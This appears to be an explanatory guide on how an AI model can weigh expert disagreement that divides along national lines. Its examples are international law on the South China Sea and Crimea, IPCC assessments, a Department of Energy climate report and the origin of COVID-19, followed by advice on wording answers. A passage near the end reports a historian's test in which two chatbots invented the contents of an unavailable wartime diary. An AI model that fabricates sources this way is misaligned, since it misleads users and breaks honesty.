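In *Is International Law International?* (2017), the Australian lawyer Anthea Roberts compared professors and textbooks at leading law schools, mainly in China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. She describes international lawyers as a "divisible college", whose members belong to partly separate national communities. Scoville (2017), in *The Divisible College of International Lawyers*, reports her finding that most French and Russian professors had studied law only at home, while most British professors held degrees from several countries. Roberts also found that American casebooks cited mainly American judgments, while Russian and British textbooks relied heavily on international courts.

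Lawyers who study from different cases may sincerely disagree about what the law is. But Scoville points out that nobody has shown how much a course in international law permanently changes students' views. In his 2014 survey, every Russian law school required one and only 3 percent of British schools did, so the same textbook bias could matter a great deal in one country and hardly at all in another.

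The study has other limits. Roberts chose five elite law schools in each country, as an article on Völkerrechtsblog notes, and she couldn't read all the foreign material herself. Hernández, in *E Pluribus Unum? (A Divisible College?)*, worries that her focus on the Security Council's five permanent members may reproduce the imbalance of power she describes. He also reports her warning that describing different national views does not make them equally good.

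Lawyers' freedom to dissent may matter more than their textbooks. On the international law blog Opinio Juris, Marko Milanovic, who studied law in Belgrade, recalls an official textbook that put the word "Tribunal" in scare quotes when discussing the UN court for Yugoslav war crimes. In *Mobility and Freedom in the International Legal Academia* (Opinio Juris, 2018), he reports that Russian academic lawyers agreed almost totally with their government on Crimea, as Chinese academic lawyers did with theirs on the South China Sea.

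Milanovic expects readers to object that Western lawyers also agree with their governments about Crimea. He answers that Western lawyers were among the fiercest critics of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, resigned because she thought the invasion unlawful. In 2010 a Dutch committee of inquiry found that the invasion had no adequate legal mandate, although the Dutch government had supported it politically. Milanovic still thinks American professors side with their government more often than European professors do, partly because many of them used to work for it. A model should therefore give somewhat less weight to American lawyers' agreement that American uses of force are legal, but it should discount that agreement less than it would agreement among lawyers who could lose their careers for dissenting.

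### The South China Sea award

China's maps show a "nine-dash line" around most of the South China Sea. In January 2013 the Philippines began a case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both had ratified. China refused to take part. The convention gives each coastal state an exclusive economic zone, usually up to 200 nautical miles wide, where it alone controls fishing, oil and gas.

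A separate tribunal of five arbitrators decided the case, though news reports often attribute the ruling to the Permanent Court of Arbitration or to "the UN". The Permanent Court of Arbitration served only as the tribunal's registry, according to the court's *The South China Sea Arbitration*. The tribunal announced a unanimous award in a press release of July 12, 2016, which the Philippine magazine Maritime Review reprinted in *UN Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) Ruling on South China Sea* (2016).

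The arbitrators held that any historic rights China had to resources in these waters ended where they conflicted with another state's economic zone. They then considered the Spratly Islands, which several states claim. Under Article 121 of the convention, "rocks" that cannot sustain human habitation or an economic life of their own have no economic zone. The arbitrators held that an island qualifies for a zone only if, in its natural condition, it can support a stable community or an economic life that doesn't depend on outside supplies. Even Itu Aba failed this test, although it is about 1.4 kilometres long and has wells and a Taiwanese garrison.

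The arbitrators therefore found that no Chinese zone from the Spratlys could overlap with the Philippines' zone, and that China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration and by building an artificial island at Mischief Reef. They also found that China had unlawfully kept out Filipino fishermen with traditional rights to fish at Scarborough Shoal. They did not decide who owns any of the islands.

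#### The case against the award

Chinese scholars mainly argue that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, a case the Chinese Society of International Law (2018) presents at book length in *The South China Sea Arbitration Awards*. They regard the dispute as one about who owns land, which the convention doesn't govern. The convention also lets states opt out of compulsory rulings on sea boundaries and historic titles, as China did in 2006. ICAS's *South China Sea Arbitration at 10* similarly argues that such procedures must rest on the parties' consent and stay within agreed limits. ICAS is a Washington think tank with ties to a Chinese state research institute.

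The arbitrators replied that they could decide what zones a rock generates without deciding who owns it. They held that a "historic title" means sovereignty, while China had claimed only rights to resources. They also reasoned that if China had no overlapping zone, there was no boundary to draw. That reasoning depends on Itu Aba being a rock. If it were a full island, much of the ruling on Mischief Reef would fall outside their jurisdiction.

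Some outside experts share the doubts about jurisdiction. Stefan Talmon, a German professor, argued in 2014 that the tribunal should not hear the case. Julian Ku, an American professor, is sympathetic to the argument on jurisdiction in Opinio Juris' *Is International Law….Law?* (2018), but there he calls the claim that the award isn't binding "ultimately ridiculous".

China calls the 2016 South China Sea award void because a tribunal cannot give itself powers that states never granted. Awards can be void if arbitrators exceed their powers. But under Article 288 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the tribunal itself decides any dispute about its jurisdiction, and under Article 296 its decision is final for the parties. When Nicaragua declared a 1906 boundary award void, the ICJ examined its reasons and held in 1960 that the award was binding. A losing state can't settle whether an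 award is void by its own declaration, even if all its lawyers agree.

Milanovic thinks the lack of disagreement in China is a sign of pressure. The question of jurisdiction is technical and open to reasonable argument, so he would expect Chinese lawyers to disagree about it if they were free to. More direct evidence comes from Ku, whose argument was published in Chinese on a *Financial Times* site. Censors removed it from the Chinese internet but left Chinese scholars' replies online. If a model learned about the dispute from Chinese websites, its training data could therefore include several rebuttals of Ku's argument but not the argument itself.

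China's absence also left the arbitrators without a full defence of its position. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lawyer who led Philippines' case says Beijing's boycott made his job harder* (2016), the Philippines' lead counsel, Paul Reichler, said this turned the tribunal into China's lawyers. He had a reason to stress this, since he was explaining why his job had been hard, but the convention does require a tribunal to check that a claim is right on the facts and the law when the other party is absent.

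#### What a model can state as settled

| Claim | What a model can say |
|---|---|
| The award binds China and the Philippines | Yes, under the convention, although China rejects it |
| It binds Vietnam, Malaysia or the United States | No, but they may cite it as an interpretation of the convention |
| China has exclusive resource rights throughout the nine-dash line | No, as far as the Philippines' zone is concerned; elsewhere the same reasoning applies but no ruling binds |
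| The tribunal was right to take the case | It had the power to decide this, and specialists still argue about whether it decided correctly |
| Itu Aba has no economic zone | Binding between the two states; the general test is contested |
| Who owns the Spratlys and Scarborough Shoal | The tribunal did not decide |

The third claim is safer than it would seem from a headcount of Chinese scholars. ICAS's *No Restraint*, which criticises the award, concedes that the convention superseded any exclusive Chinese rights to fish or extract minerals in these waters. It argues only for shared access to traditional fishing grounds. An institute with Chinese ties has little reason to give up the claim to exclusive rights unless the legal case for that claim is weak.

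A model should be more cautious about the general test for islands because Western states also have a stake in it. The United States claims economic zones around Howland and Baker Islands, and France claims one around Clipperton. All three islands are small and remote, with no permanent inhabitants. A model that applies the test to Itu Aba should be willing to apply it to these islands too.

The model should treat American defiance the same way. In 1986 the ICJ ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States had walked out of the case after losing on jurisdiction, and it rejected the judgment, which was also binding. Ku notes that American scholars, unlike Chinese ones in 2016, criticised their government's defiance.

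### Crimea

The legal rule is clearer in the dispute over Crimea, but there is no comparable ruling on ownership. Russian troops took control of the peninsula in February 2014, and Russia annexed it on March 18, two days after a referendum. In 2020 an arbitral tribunal in a case about the surrounding waters declined to decide whose territory Crimea was. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had effective control from February 27, more than two weeks before the referendum, but did not rule on whether the annexation was lawful.

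The UN Charter bans the use of force against another state's territorial integrity. It binds both Russia and Ukraine, and Russia also promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders. Milanovic considers the norms at stake perfectly clear, unlike the jurisdictional question in the South China Sea.

Russian lawyers answer that Crimea's people exercised their right to self-determination, as Kosovo's did when it declared independence from Serbia in 2008. In 2010 the ICJ advised that Kosovo's declaration had not violated international law. But the court didn't decide whether Kosovo had a right to secede, and it distinguished declarations connected with an unlawful use of force. In its own submission in that case, Russia accepted secession without the parent state's consent only in extreme circumstances, such as an armed attack by that state that threatened the people's existence. Nothing like that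 had happened in Crimea. Russia took this position five years before it had a reason to want a looser rule, so the submission is better evidence of the law than what Russian lawyers have written since.

NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Security Council's authorisation, and an independent commission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". The bombing is a reason to criticise NATO too under the same rule, but it doesn't weaken the rule.

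A model can therefore state that the annexation of Crimea violated international law, and report that Russia's government and nearly all Russian academic lawyers disagree. It should add that since May 2014 Russian law has punished public calls to violate the country's territorial integrity, and that it treats Crimea as part of that territory. The model can leave open whether international law ever lets an oppressed people secede without the state's consent.

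### Is the international view only a Western one?

Someone in Beijing or Moscow could fairly object that "international lawyers agree" often means that professors at a few Western universities agree. These professors publish in English, the ICJ cites them, and they train many of the people who become judges and arbitrators elsewhere. Four of the five arbitrators in the South China Sea case were European and the fifth, Thomas Mensah, was from Ghana, though China could have appointed one and declined.

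The reply is that the law doesn't rest on those professors, because developing countries were largely responsible for creating the economic zone that defeated China's claim. Latin American and African governments pressed for it in the 1970s, with China's support, against maritime powers that wanted to fish off other countries' coasts. China ratified the convention in 1996, though the United States never has.

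Votes by states give more mixed support. In March 2014 the General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity by 100 votes to 11, but 58 states abstained, including China, India, Brazil and South Africa, and another 24 did not vote. This vote does not show that the whole world condemned Russia. But abstaining is different from accepting Russia's legal theory, and very few governments have recognised Crimea as Russian.

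In March 2022 the ICJ voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine. The Russian and Chinese judges dissented, as one would expect from Dyevre's findings. But judges from Morocco, Somalia, Uganda, Lebanon, Jamaica and India voted for the order, even though India's government had been abstaining in UN votes on the war. The order concerned the invasion, not the status of Crimea, but the vote shows that judges from outside the West can support a legal conclusion that Russia opposes.

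This reply works less well where a treaty is vague. Arbitrators have to decide what "human habitation" means on a coral island, and the scholars they read most will influence the answer most. Zammit Borda and colleagues doubt that adding writers from more regions is enough, because scholars persuade by argument and don't represent their countries. They want courts to engage with different ways of thinking about law. A model can do part of this by searching Chinese, Spanish and Arabic scholarship for readings of Article 121 that are missing from English-language work, and testing each against the treaty's wording and what states have done since it was adopted.

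## Using assessment bodies when scientists divide

Governments use assessment bodies for scientific questions that no court can rule on, such as how fast the sea will rise. One is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations' weather and environment agencies founded in 1988. Its members are governments, including some that depend on selling oil and others whose land may disappear under the sea. Scientists write its reports by reviewing existing studies instead of doing new ones.

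Climate scientists rarely disagree along national lines about whether people are warming the planet, but their governments have conflicting interests in the answer. A model that relies on an IPCC report therefore needs to distinguish the parts scientists wrote from the parts governments negotiated.

### How the IPCC writes a report

In each cycle of several years, the IPCC produces three main reports, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (cutting emissions). Each report goes through five steps.

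1. Governments approve an outline. Some have used this step to keep subjects out. According to *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, governments have at times opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", partly because oil producers wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change.

2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. On its nominations page, the IPCC lists the criteria, which include expertise, range of views, region, gender and a mix of newcomers and veterans. It also checks candidates for conflicts of interest.

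3. The authors write a first draft without governments, and outside experts comment on it. Anyone with relevant expertise can register as a reviewer.

4. The authors revise the draft, and both governments and experts comment on the second version. Review editors check that the authors have considered every substantive comment. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, notes that these editors must also ensure that the text reflects genuine controversies.

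5. The authors draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through it line by line, with authors present, until nobody objects to any sentence.

The IPCC's 2021 physical science report had 234 authors, who dealt with 78,007 review comments. The panel publishes the comments afterwards with the reviewers' names, so anyone can check how the authors answered a critic.

### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

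IPCC authors use two scales, confidence and likelihood. Confidence describes how well a finding is supported. The authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels from very low to very high. Each likelihood term stands for a fixed range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
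| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The 2021 report uses both scales for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Its best estimate is 3°C, with a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C (high confidence). "Likely" means there is at least a 66 percent chance that the true value is in the range, and "high confidence" means that the evidence behind the range is strong. The "very likely" range is 2°C (high confidence) to 5°C (medium confidence), so the evidence against a value below 2°C is stronger than the evidence against a value above 5°C.

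Agreement between studies can mislead in the same way as agreement between historians. Reto Knutti and colleagues showed in 2013 that many climate models share code and therefore errors, so twenty models may amount to far fewer than twenty independent ones. For climate sensitivity, the 2021 assessment used evidence with separate origins, including thermometer records, traces of ancient climates and the physics of clouds, so a mistake in dating an ice core wouldn't affect the thermometer readings.

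### What governments can and cannot change

In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the mitigation report. The authors' draft had graphs that sorted countries into four income groups and showed that most of the recent growth in emissions had come from upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China. Several developing countries objected, and the graphs were removed from the summary.

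The objectors mainly worried about how others would use the groups. The 1992 UN climate convention gives heavier duties to a fixed list of developed countries, and a new grouping by income could have supported a demand that China or Brazil take on more. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, who helped write the report, complained in *Science* that year that the summary had lost information policymakers needed. Their co-authors Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha replied that the choice of categories has political consequences and that governments had reason to care about it. The dispute was over classification, since the emissions figures would have been the same under any grouping.

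The delegates could not remove the graphs from the full report. Governments approve the summary line by line, but they accept the chapters and the longer technical summary only as a whole, and the income groups are still in both. Under the IPCC's rules (IPCC, 2018), the lead authors are responsible for the chapters. They may have to adjust a chapter to match the approved summary, but they must list the changes.

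So governments can delete a finding from the summary, soften it or add heavy qualifications, but they cannot make the authors approve a sentence that contradicts the chapters. If the summary doesn't cover a subject, a model should therefore check the chapters, just as it should look elsewhere when a joint history commission leaves something out.

Government approval also makes some sentences more credible. In 2021 delegates of 195 governments, including those of Saudi Arabia and Russia, approved the statement that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. An oil exporter that accepts this is speaking against its own interest. Its approval is weaker evidence than a scientist's statement against interest, because a delegation may concede one sentence to win another, but any government that wanted weaker wording had the chance to argue for it.

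### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments have failed six times to agree when to publish the next three reports. One group wants all three published in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", in which countries review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement. The climate news site Carbon Brief reports in its *Q&A* (2026) that India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation later.

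The proposed schedules are at most ten months apart. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four options that emerged in Addis Ababa in October. The earliest would finish the last report in September 2028 and the latest in July 2029. Supporters of a later date point out that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, and they fear that a rushed schedule would leave out researchers from developing countries. But small island states, which are also developing countries, want the reports early, and one Pacific envoy called the delay a "travesty".

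The budget became part of the same quarrel. At an online meeting in early December, governments agreed only a partial budget for 2027 and postponed talks on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that its work could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the announcement "misleading" because the conditions are so difficult.

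The quarrel does not make the 2021 estimate of climate sensitivity less reliable, because the estimate was finished before the quarrel began. But it does mean that the newest full assessment is ageing. The assessment's physical science report covers only research accepted by January 2021, so a model needs later studies for anything that has changed since.

### The United States leaves and its scientists stay

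On January 7, 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum ordering the United States to withdraw from the IPCC (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). The government had already missed both IPCC sessions in 2025 and stopped nominating authors. It was the IPCC's largest donor in 2024, giving about $1.8 million, according to *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* (Harvey and Schonhardt, 2026).

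American universities formed an alliance, hosted by the American Geophysical Union (AGU), to nominate authors themselves. AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* reports that more than 70 US citizens and US-based experts are still serving as authors, review editors or committee members. But the American share has shrunk. Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* counts 46 American authors on the three main reports, compared with 210 in the fifth assessment.

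The withdrawal is not evidence that American scientists have changed their minds. A model should be just as careful with announcements about what the IPCC has done. After the UN climate talks of November 2026, Trump wrote that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier science. Yandell (2026), in *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’*, found that this had not happened. Trump was most likely distorting other scientists' proposal for updated emissions scenarios.

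### When a government commissions its own dissenters

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy released a 140-page report on greenhouse gases and the American climate (Department of Energy, 2025). Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose its five authors, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. The department published the report as part of the Environmental Protection Agency's proposal to repeal the 2009 "endangerment finding", the legal basis for American limits on greenhouse gases. The agency completed the repeal in February 2026, relying mainly on legal arguments.

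The five are qualified. Christy was a lead author of the IPCC's 2001 report, and he and Spencer built the first global temperature record from satellites. But Wright's way of choosing them makes their agreement nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose there are 5,000 climate scientists and only 1 percent of them doubt the mainstream view. A minister could still easily find five who agree with one another among the 50 doubters. Those five would have agreed whether they were right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement is about one.

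Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organised more than 85 experts, who published *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025) within about a month. They recommended that the department use the IPCC assessments and the US National Climate Assessment instead. They accused the five of using evidence selectively, and Kopp said the five had misrepresented his own research. Carbon Brief, working with dozens of scientists, found at least 100 false or misleading statements in the department's report. In September the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute.

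The critics also attacked the procedure because the group had met in secret and its text had no outside peer review before publication. The department answered that its own scientists had reviewed the text. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees.

According to DeSmog's *Scores of Climate Experts Condemn Trump Climate Report as ‘Junk Science’*, Curry called the experts' review "comprehensive" but, after skimming it, saw nothing that would change the report's conclusions. She also joked that a review written in 30 days undermined the complaint that her group had worked too fast in four months. She has a point, because speed alone doesn't make a report wrong. She has long argued that the IPCC's search for consensus pushes dissenters aside. Her worry about independence is reasonable, but Christy's role in 2001 and McKitrick's as a reviewer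 of three IPCC assessments show that dissenters could take part.

A model should set the group's headcount aside and compare its claims with the IPCC's one at a time.

| Claim in the Energy Department report | What IPCC authors found in 2021–22 | What a model can say |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide causes warming | Human influence is unequivocal | Both agree |
| US records don't show more frequent or intense hurricanes, tornadoes, floods or droughts | Low confidence in long-term trends in the number of tropical cyclones; a likely rise in the share of major ones worldwide; more heavy rain over most land with good data | Partly right for hurricane numbers; misleading as a general claim about extremes |
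| Warming is less damaging to the economy than people commonly believe | Estimates of damage differ too much to give a robust range | The size is uncertain, which doesn't show that it is small |
| Aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good | In most studies, the benefits of limiting warming to 2°C exceed the costs (medium confidence) | Most studies disagree; the answer also depends on how much future people's losses count |

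If a user asks about the report, the model should explain who commissioned it and what specialists found wrong with it. It should not present "the IPCC" and "the Energy Department's scientists" as two halves of a divided field. The same applies if Saudi Arabia, Germany or China picks five scientists whose views it already knows, even if those scientists exaggerate the danger.

### The origin of COVID-19

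The World Health Organization has an advisory group of 27 experts from different countries who study where new diseases come from. In its report of June 27, 2025, the group concluded that most of the available scientific evidence supported a spillover of the COVID-19 virus from animals, directly from bats or through another species. It could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the information it needed.

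WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold at markets in Wuhan, and information about the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. The group also lacked access to the intelligence behind other governments' assessments. It did not reach full consensus. One member resigned, and three others asked for their names to be removed.

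The American and Chinese governments have each published an account that blames the other country or clears its own. In April 2025 the White House put up a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the "true origins" of COVID-19. Later that month, the Chinese government published a white paper in which it called such a leak extremely unlikely and suggested that the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States. American intelligence agencies disagree with one another. In 2023 several leaned towards a natural origin, while the CIA moved to a laboratory origin in January 2025, all with low confidence.

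China's white paper relied on a 2021 joint study by 17 Chinese and 17 international experts, who rated a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" as the origin of COVID-19. The phrase resembles the IPCC's likelihood terms, but the team did not attach a percentage to it. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international side, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had let the report discuss the laboratory hypothesis only if it did not recommend specific studies of it. A model should not treat the phrase as a probability.

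Adding more experts would not have solved the problem in 2025, because they would all have read the same incomplete file, like the juries that Dietrich and List studied.

China's refusal to release the laboratory records is only weak evidence of a leak, because its government is secretive whether or not there was an accident. Suppose it would withhold the records with probability 0.9 if there had been an accident and 0.7 if there had not. The refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, which raises a 50 percent probability of a leak only to 56 percent. China also failed to supply details about the market animals, which would matter most if the virus came from them.

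One explanation can be more likely than the other even while the question is unresolved. In a survey of 168 experts that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, published in 2024, respondents on average put the probability of a natural origin at 77 percent and of a research accident at 21 percent. They had no access to the missing records either. A model can say that the published evidence favours an animal origin and that nobody has excluded a laboratory accident, and it can name the records that could change the answer.

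### Do panels play down danger?

A panel that needs everyone's agreement may settle on whatever its most cautious member will accept. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that climate scientists tend to do this, partly because their profession values restraint and punishes false alarms more than failures to warn.

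Sea level is their best example. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues (2012) found that it had risen by 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 2 millimetres. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s but left out possible rapid changes in ice flow, which it considered too poorly understood. The next report raised the top of the range to 98 centimetres by 2100. Readers who took 59 centimetres as the worst case had misread the 2007 report, but it was an easy mistake to make.

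The IPCC has also made errors of overestimation. In 1990 it projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued to grow, but the planet has warmed by about 0.2°C per decade since, partly because some emissions grew more slowly than assumed. Its 2007 report on impacts included a badly exaggerated claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The IPCC admitted the mistake in 2010, and the world's science academies then reviewed its procedures.

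IPCC reports now describe some dangers that scientists can't rule out, as well as the range they consider likely. The 2021 report warns, with low confidence, that sea level could rise by nearly two metres by 2100 under very high emissions. An AI model that leaves this out because of the words "low confidence" would understate the risk. For decisions about a nuclear plant or a sea wall, the unlikely outcome may matter more than the best estimate.

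### Whose research the panels read

Carbon Brief found that 42 percent of authors for the next three IPCC reports work at institutions in the global south, a record. By citizenship the share is 50 percent, so many southern scientists on the panel work in the north. The global south has far more than half the world's people, and even these shares can overstate its influence. Before the December meeting, more than 30 African countries warned the IPCC about poor internet connections and electricity. Carbon Brief's later *Q&A* (2026) cites a negotiator from Chad who said that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. A 2025 session in China ran over by more than 30 hours, and many small delegations had to leave before the final decisions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*.

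The literature is more lopsided than the author list. The *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023) found that only 20 percent of responses from the 2021 physical science report's authors indicated that a chapter had assessed research in languages other than English. Max Callaghan and colleagues (2021) used machine learning to sort about 100,000 studies of climate impacts and found that strong evidence linking local impacts to human-caused warming was about twice as common in rich countries as in poor ones. A model that found few studies of drought damage in Chad might wrongly conclude that there had been little damage.

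How much this bias matters depends on the finding. Temperature readings and the equations for radiation are the same whoever writes the chapter. The bias can do more harm in work on adaptation, where local knowledge counts, and in scenarios of future emissions. Tejal Kanitkar and colleagues (2024) examined 556 scenarios from the 2022 mitigation report and found that large income gaps between regions persisted to 2050. The IPCC had acknowledged that most scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global fairness. A scenario can therefore be a sound calculation of the cheapest way to cut emissions but a poor guide to who should pay for the cuts.

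A model can keep the IPCC's answer on global temperature and also search for research on local impacts published in Spanish, Chinese, French or Arabic. Where a region has few studies, the model should say so.

### Signs that a panel deserves deference

- Parties with opposed interests choose the members, or someone with no stake does. Wright chose all five of the Energy Department's authors.
- The panel received the data it asked for. If it didn't, its members say what is missing and which conclusions depend on it, as the WHO group did.
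- Outside critics can comment before publication, and anyone can read their comments and the replies.
- The authors rate their certainty finding by finding, on a scale with published definitions.
- Members can dissent in print without losing their place.
- Governments cannot edit the detailed chapters, even if they negotiate the summary.
- Some findings are unwelcome to the people who paid for the work.
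- The panel has admitted mistakes and changed its procedures because of them.

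## Writing the answer

A model can weigh the experts correctly and still mislead readers about the result. "Historians disagree about who shot the prisoners at Katyn" was true in 1980, but it would have left readers thinking the question was open. The model has to show how much support each view has, and why.

### From a judgement to a paragraph

An answer about a national split needs four things, usually in this order:

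1. The best-supported answer and how sure the model is of it. If no answer is well supported, the model says which part of the question is open.
2. Who disagrees, as precisely as possible, such as "most historians working in Country B".
3. Why they disagree, for example because they rely on a different chronicle or work under a law against dissent.
4. Which parts of the question depend on a definition or on values.

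A model should be careful with phrases such as "very likely", because readers may not understand them as intended. When David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what probabilities the IPCC's terms expressed, they mostly chose figures closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. People interpreted the terms more accurately when the numbers appeared next to them. A model rarely has defensible numbers for a historical claim, but it can give the reason for its confidence, as in "almost certainly, because the Politburo's order and the dates on the victims' letters agree".

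Naming dissenters is also risky because models sometimes invent sources. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) describes asking three chatbots about a Japanese schoolgirl's wartime diary that isn't available online. Gemini and ChatGPT made up its contents, while DeepSeek replied that it knew of no verifiable source. Sand, a historian of Japan, ran only one informal test, but his wider complaint that chatbots repeat the most popular sources and lose minority voices matters for anyone who disagrees with most of their country's historians. A model should name a dissenter only if it can cite something they published.

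An answer should explain the disagreement with reasons a reader can check. "Country B punishes historians who accept the claim" is better than "Country B's historians are biased", because a reader can look up the law and the statement doesn't accuse any particular historian of dishonesty. If Country B's historians also have a serious argument from the sources, the answer should include it, because a reader who hears only about the law may assume they have none.

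### How a true sentence can mislead

Order has a modest effect on readers. In an experiment with 2,004 people, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* found that summaries of debated health topics moved readers' attitudes towards the side the summary took by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes slightly more than those in the middle, but placement made no clear difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

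If the evidence favours one answer, the model should give that answer first. If it favours none, the model should present the answers in an order that stays the same in every language. Alphabetical order can change with the language: "China" comes before "Korea" in English, but *Hánguó* (Korea) comes before *Zhōngguó* (China) in romanised Chinese. Chronological order of events or theories usually works better.

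A model should say that few specialists hold a view before describing it, because giving the view less space is a poor way to show how little support it has. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed people a staged television discussion about a vaccine for an invented disease. They found no evidence that opponents of vaccination had less influence when five advocates faced one opponent than when three faced three. Warning people about false balance beforehand did reduce the opponents' influence, at least among the educated audience they tested.

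Whom a model quotes also affects how divided the experts seem. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave people a count of film critics' verdicts. Those who also read one very favourable and one very unfavourable review rated the critics' agreement at 2.53 on average, compared with 4.48 for those who read two typical reviews. If a model illustrates each country's view by quoting its most extreme historian, readers will think the two countries disagree more than they do.

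"Some historians say" doesn't tell the reader how many historians agree. "Some historians say that the Holocaust happened" is true but grossly misleading. Verbs can also mislead. If Korean historians "point out" and Chinese historians "claim", the reader learns whom to believe without being given a reason. Leaving out who did something can mislead too, as in "many civilians died at Nanjing", which omits the soldiers who killed them.

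Quotation marks around a single word can suggest doubt without arguing for it. They are appropriate when an answer discusses the word itself or attributes it to someone. A model that writes about the "genocide" of 1915 and the relocation of the Armenians has sided with the Turkish government. Putting the marks around "relocation" instead reverses the bias.

An answer should usually give both forms of a disputed place name the first time it appears. In English, "Bohai, called Balhae in Korean" is enough, and the answer can use one name after that.

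### Three model answers

Suppose a user asks whether the Ottoman government meant to destroy the Armenians in 1915. This is a factual question, and few historians outside Turkey accept the account that historians there can most safely defend.

> At least some of the Ottoman leaders almost certainly intended to destroy the Armenians. In 1915 and 1916 the government deported hundreds of thousands of Armenians. Most historians' estimates of the deaths fall between 600,000 and 1.5 million, and many of the victims died in massacres. Officials' letters from the time discuss destroying the Armenians. Nearly all historians outside Turkey accept that the killing was intended, though they disagree about when the intent formed. Turkey's government says that the deportations were a military measure and that about 300,000 people died. Historians in Turkey often defend that account, but prosecutors there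 have charged writers who questioned it under a law against insulting the nation, so the historians' agreement is weak evidence. Some Turkish historians, including Taner Akçam, reject the government's account. Whether to call these events genocide also depends on a legal definition, which most scholars think they meet.

The first sentence refers only to "some of the people in charge" because the evidence doesn't show what every official wanted. The official account appears with its own explanation and figure so readers can compare it with the rest. The law comes after that account, and only as a reason to discount historians' agreement. The evidence against the claim of military need is the officials' letters, not the law. Naming Akçam shows that the dispute isn't simply between Turks and everyone else. "Genocide" comes last because the user asked about intent. If the question were "Was it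 genocide?", the answer should open with that word, because leaving it to the end would look evasive.

The next question, who invented the radio, is mostly about credit.

> Several people contributed to radio, and who deserves the credit depends on what you mean by inventing it. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz produced and detected radio waves in Germany. In May 1895 Alexander Popov demonstrated a receiver in St Petersburg that could detect lightning. Guglielmo Marconi was experimenting with wireless signals in Italy the same year. He applied for a British patent in 1896 and founded a company to sell wireless equipment. Historians mostly agree on these events. Russians usually credit Popov, who showed his receiver in public before Marconi did. In Western Europe and North America most people credit Marconi, who turned the discovery into a way of sending messages over long distances.

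The answer lists events by date, so the language of the question doesn't determine whether Russia or the West comes first. It puts each side's criterion for "inventor" next to that side's candidate. Both criteria have awkward results. If the inventor is whoever gave the first public demonstration, Oliver Lodge has a better claim than Popov, because he demonstrated a receiver in Oxford in 1894. Henry Ford has a better claim to the car than Karl Benz if the inventor is whoever made the technology widely useful. A longer answer should include both objections, because mentioning only Lodge would weaken only the Russian case. The short answer also leaves out Jagadish Chandra Bose, whom many Indians credit, an omission that one more sentence would fix.

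For a question that outside experts also dispute, suppose a user asks whether the Roman population stayed in Dacia after the emperor Aurelian withdrew.

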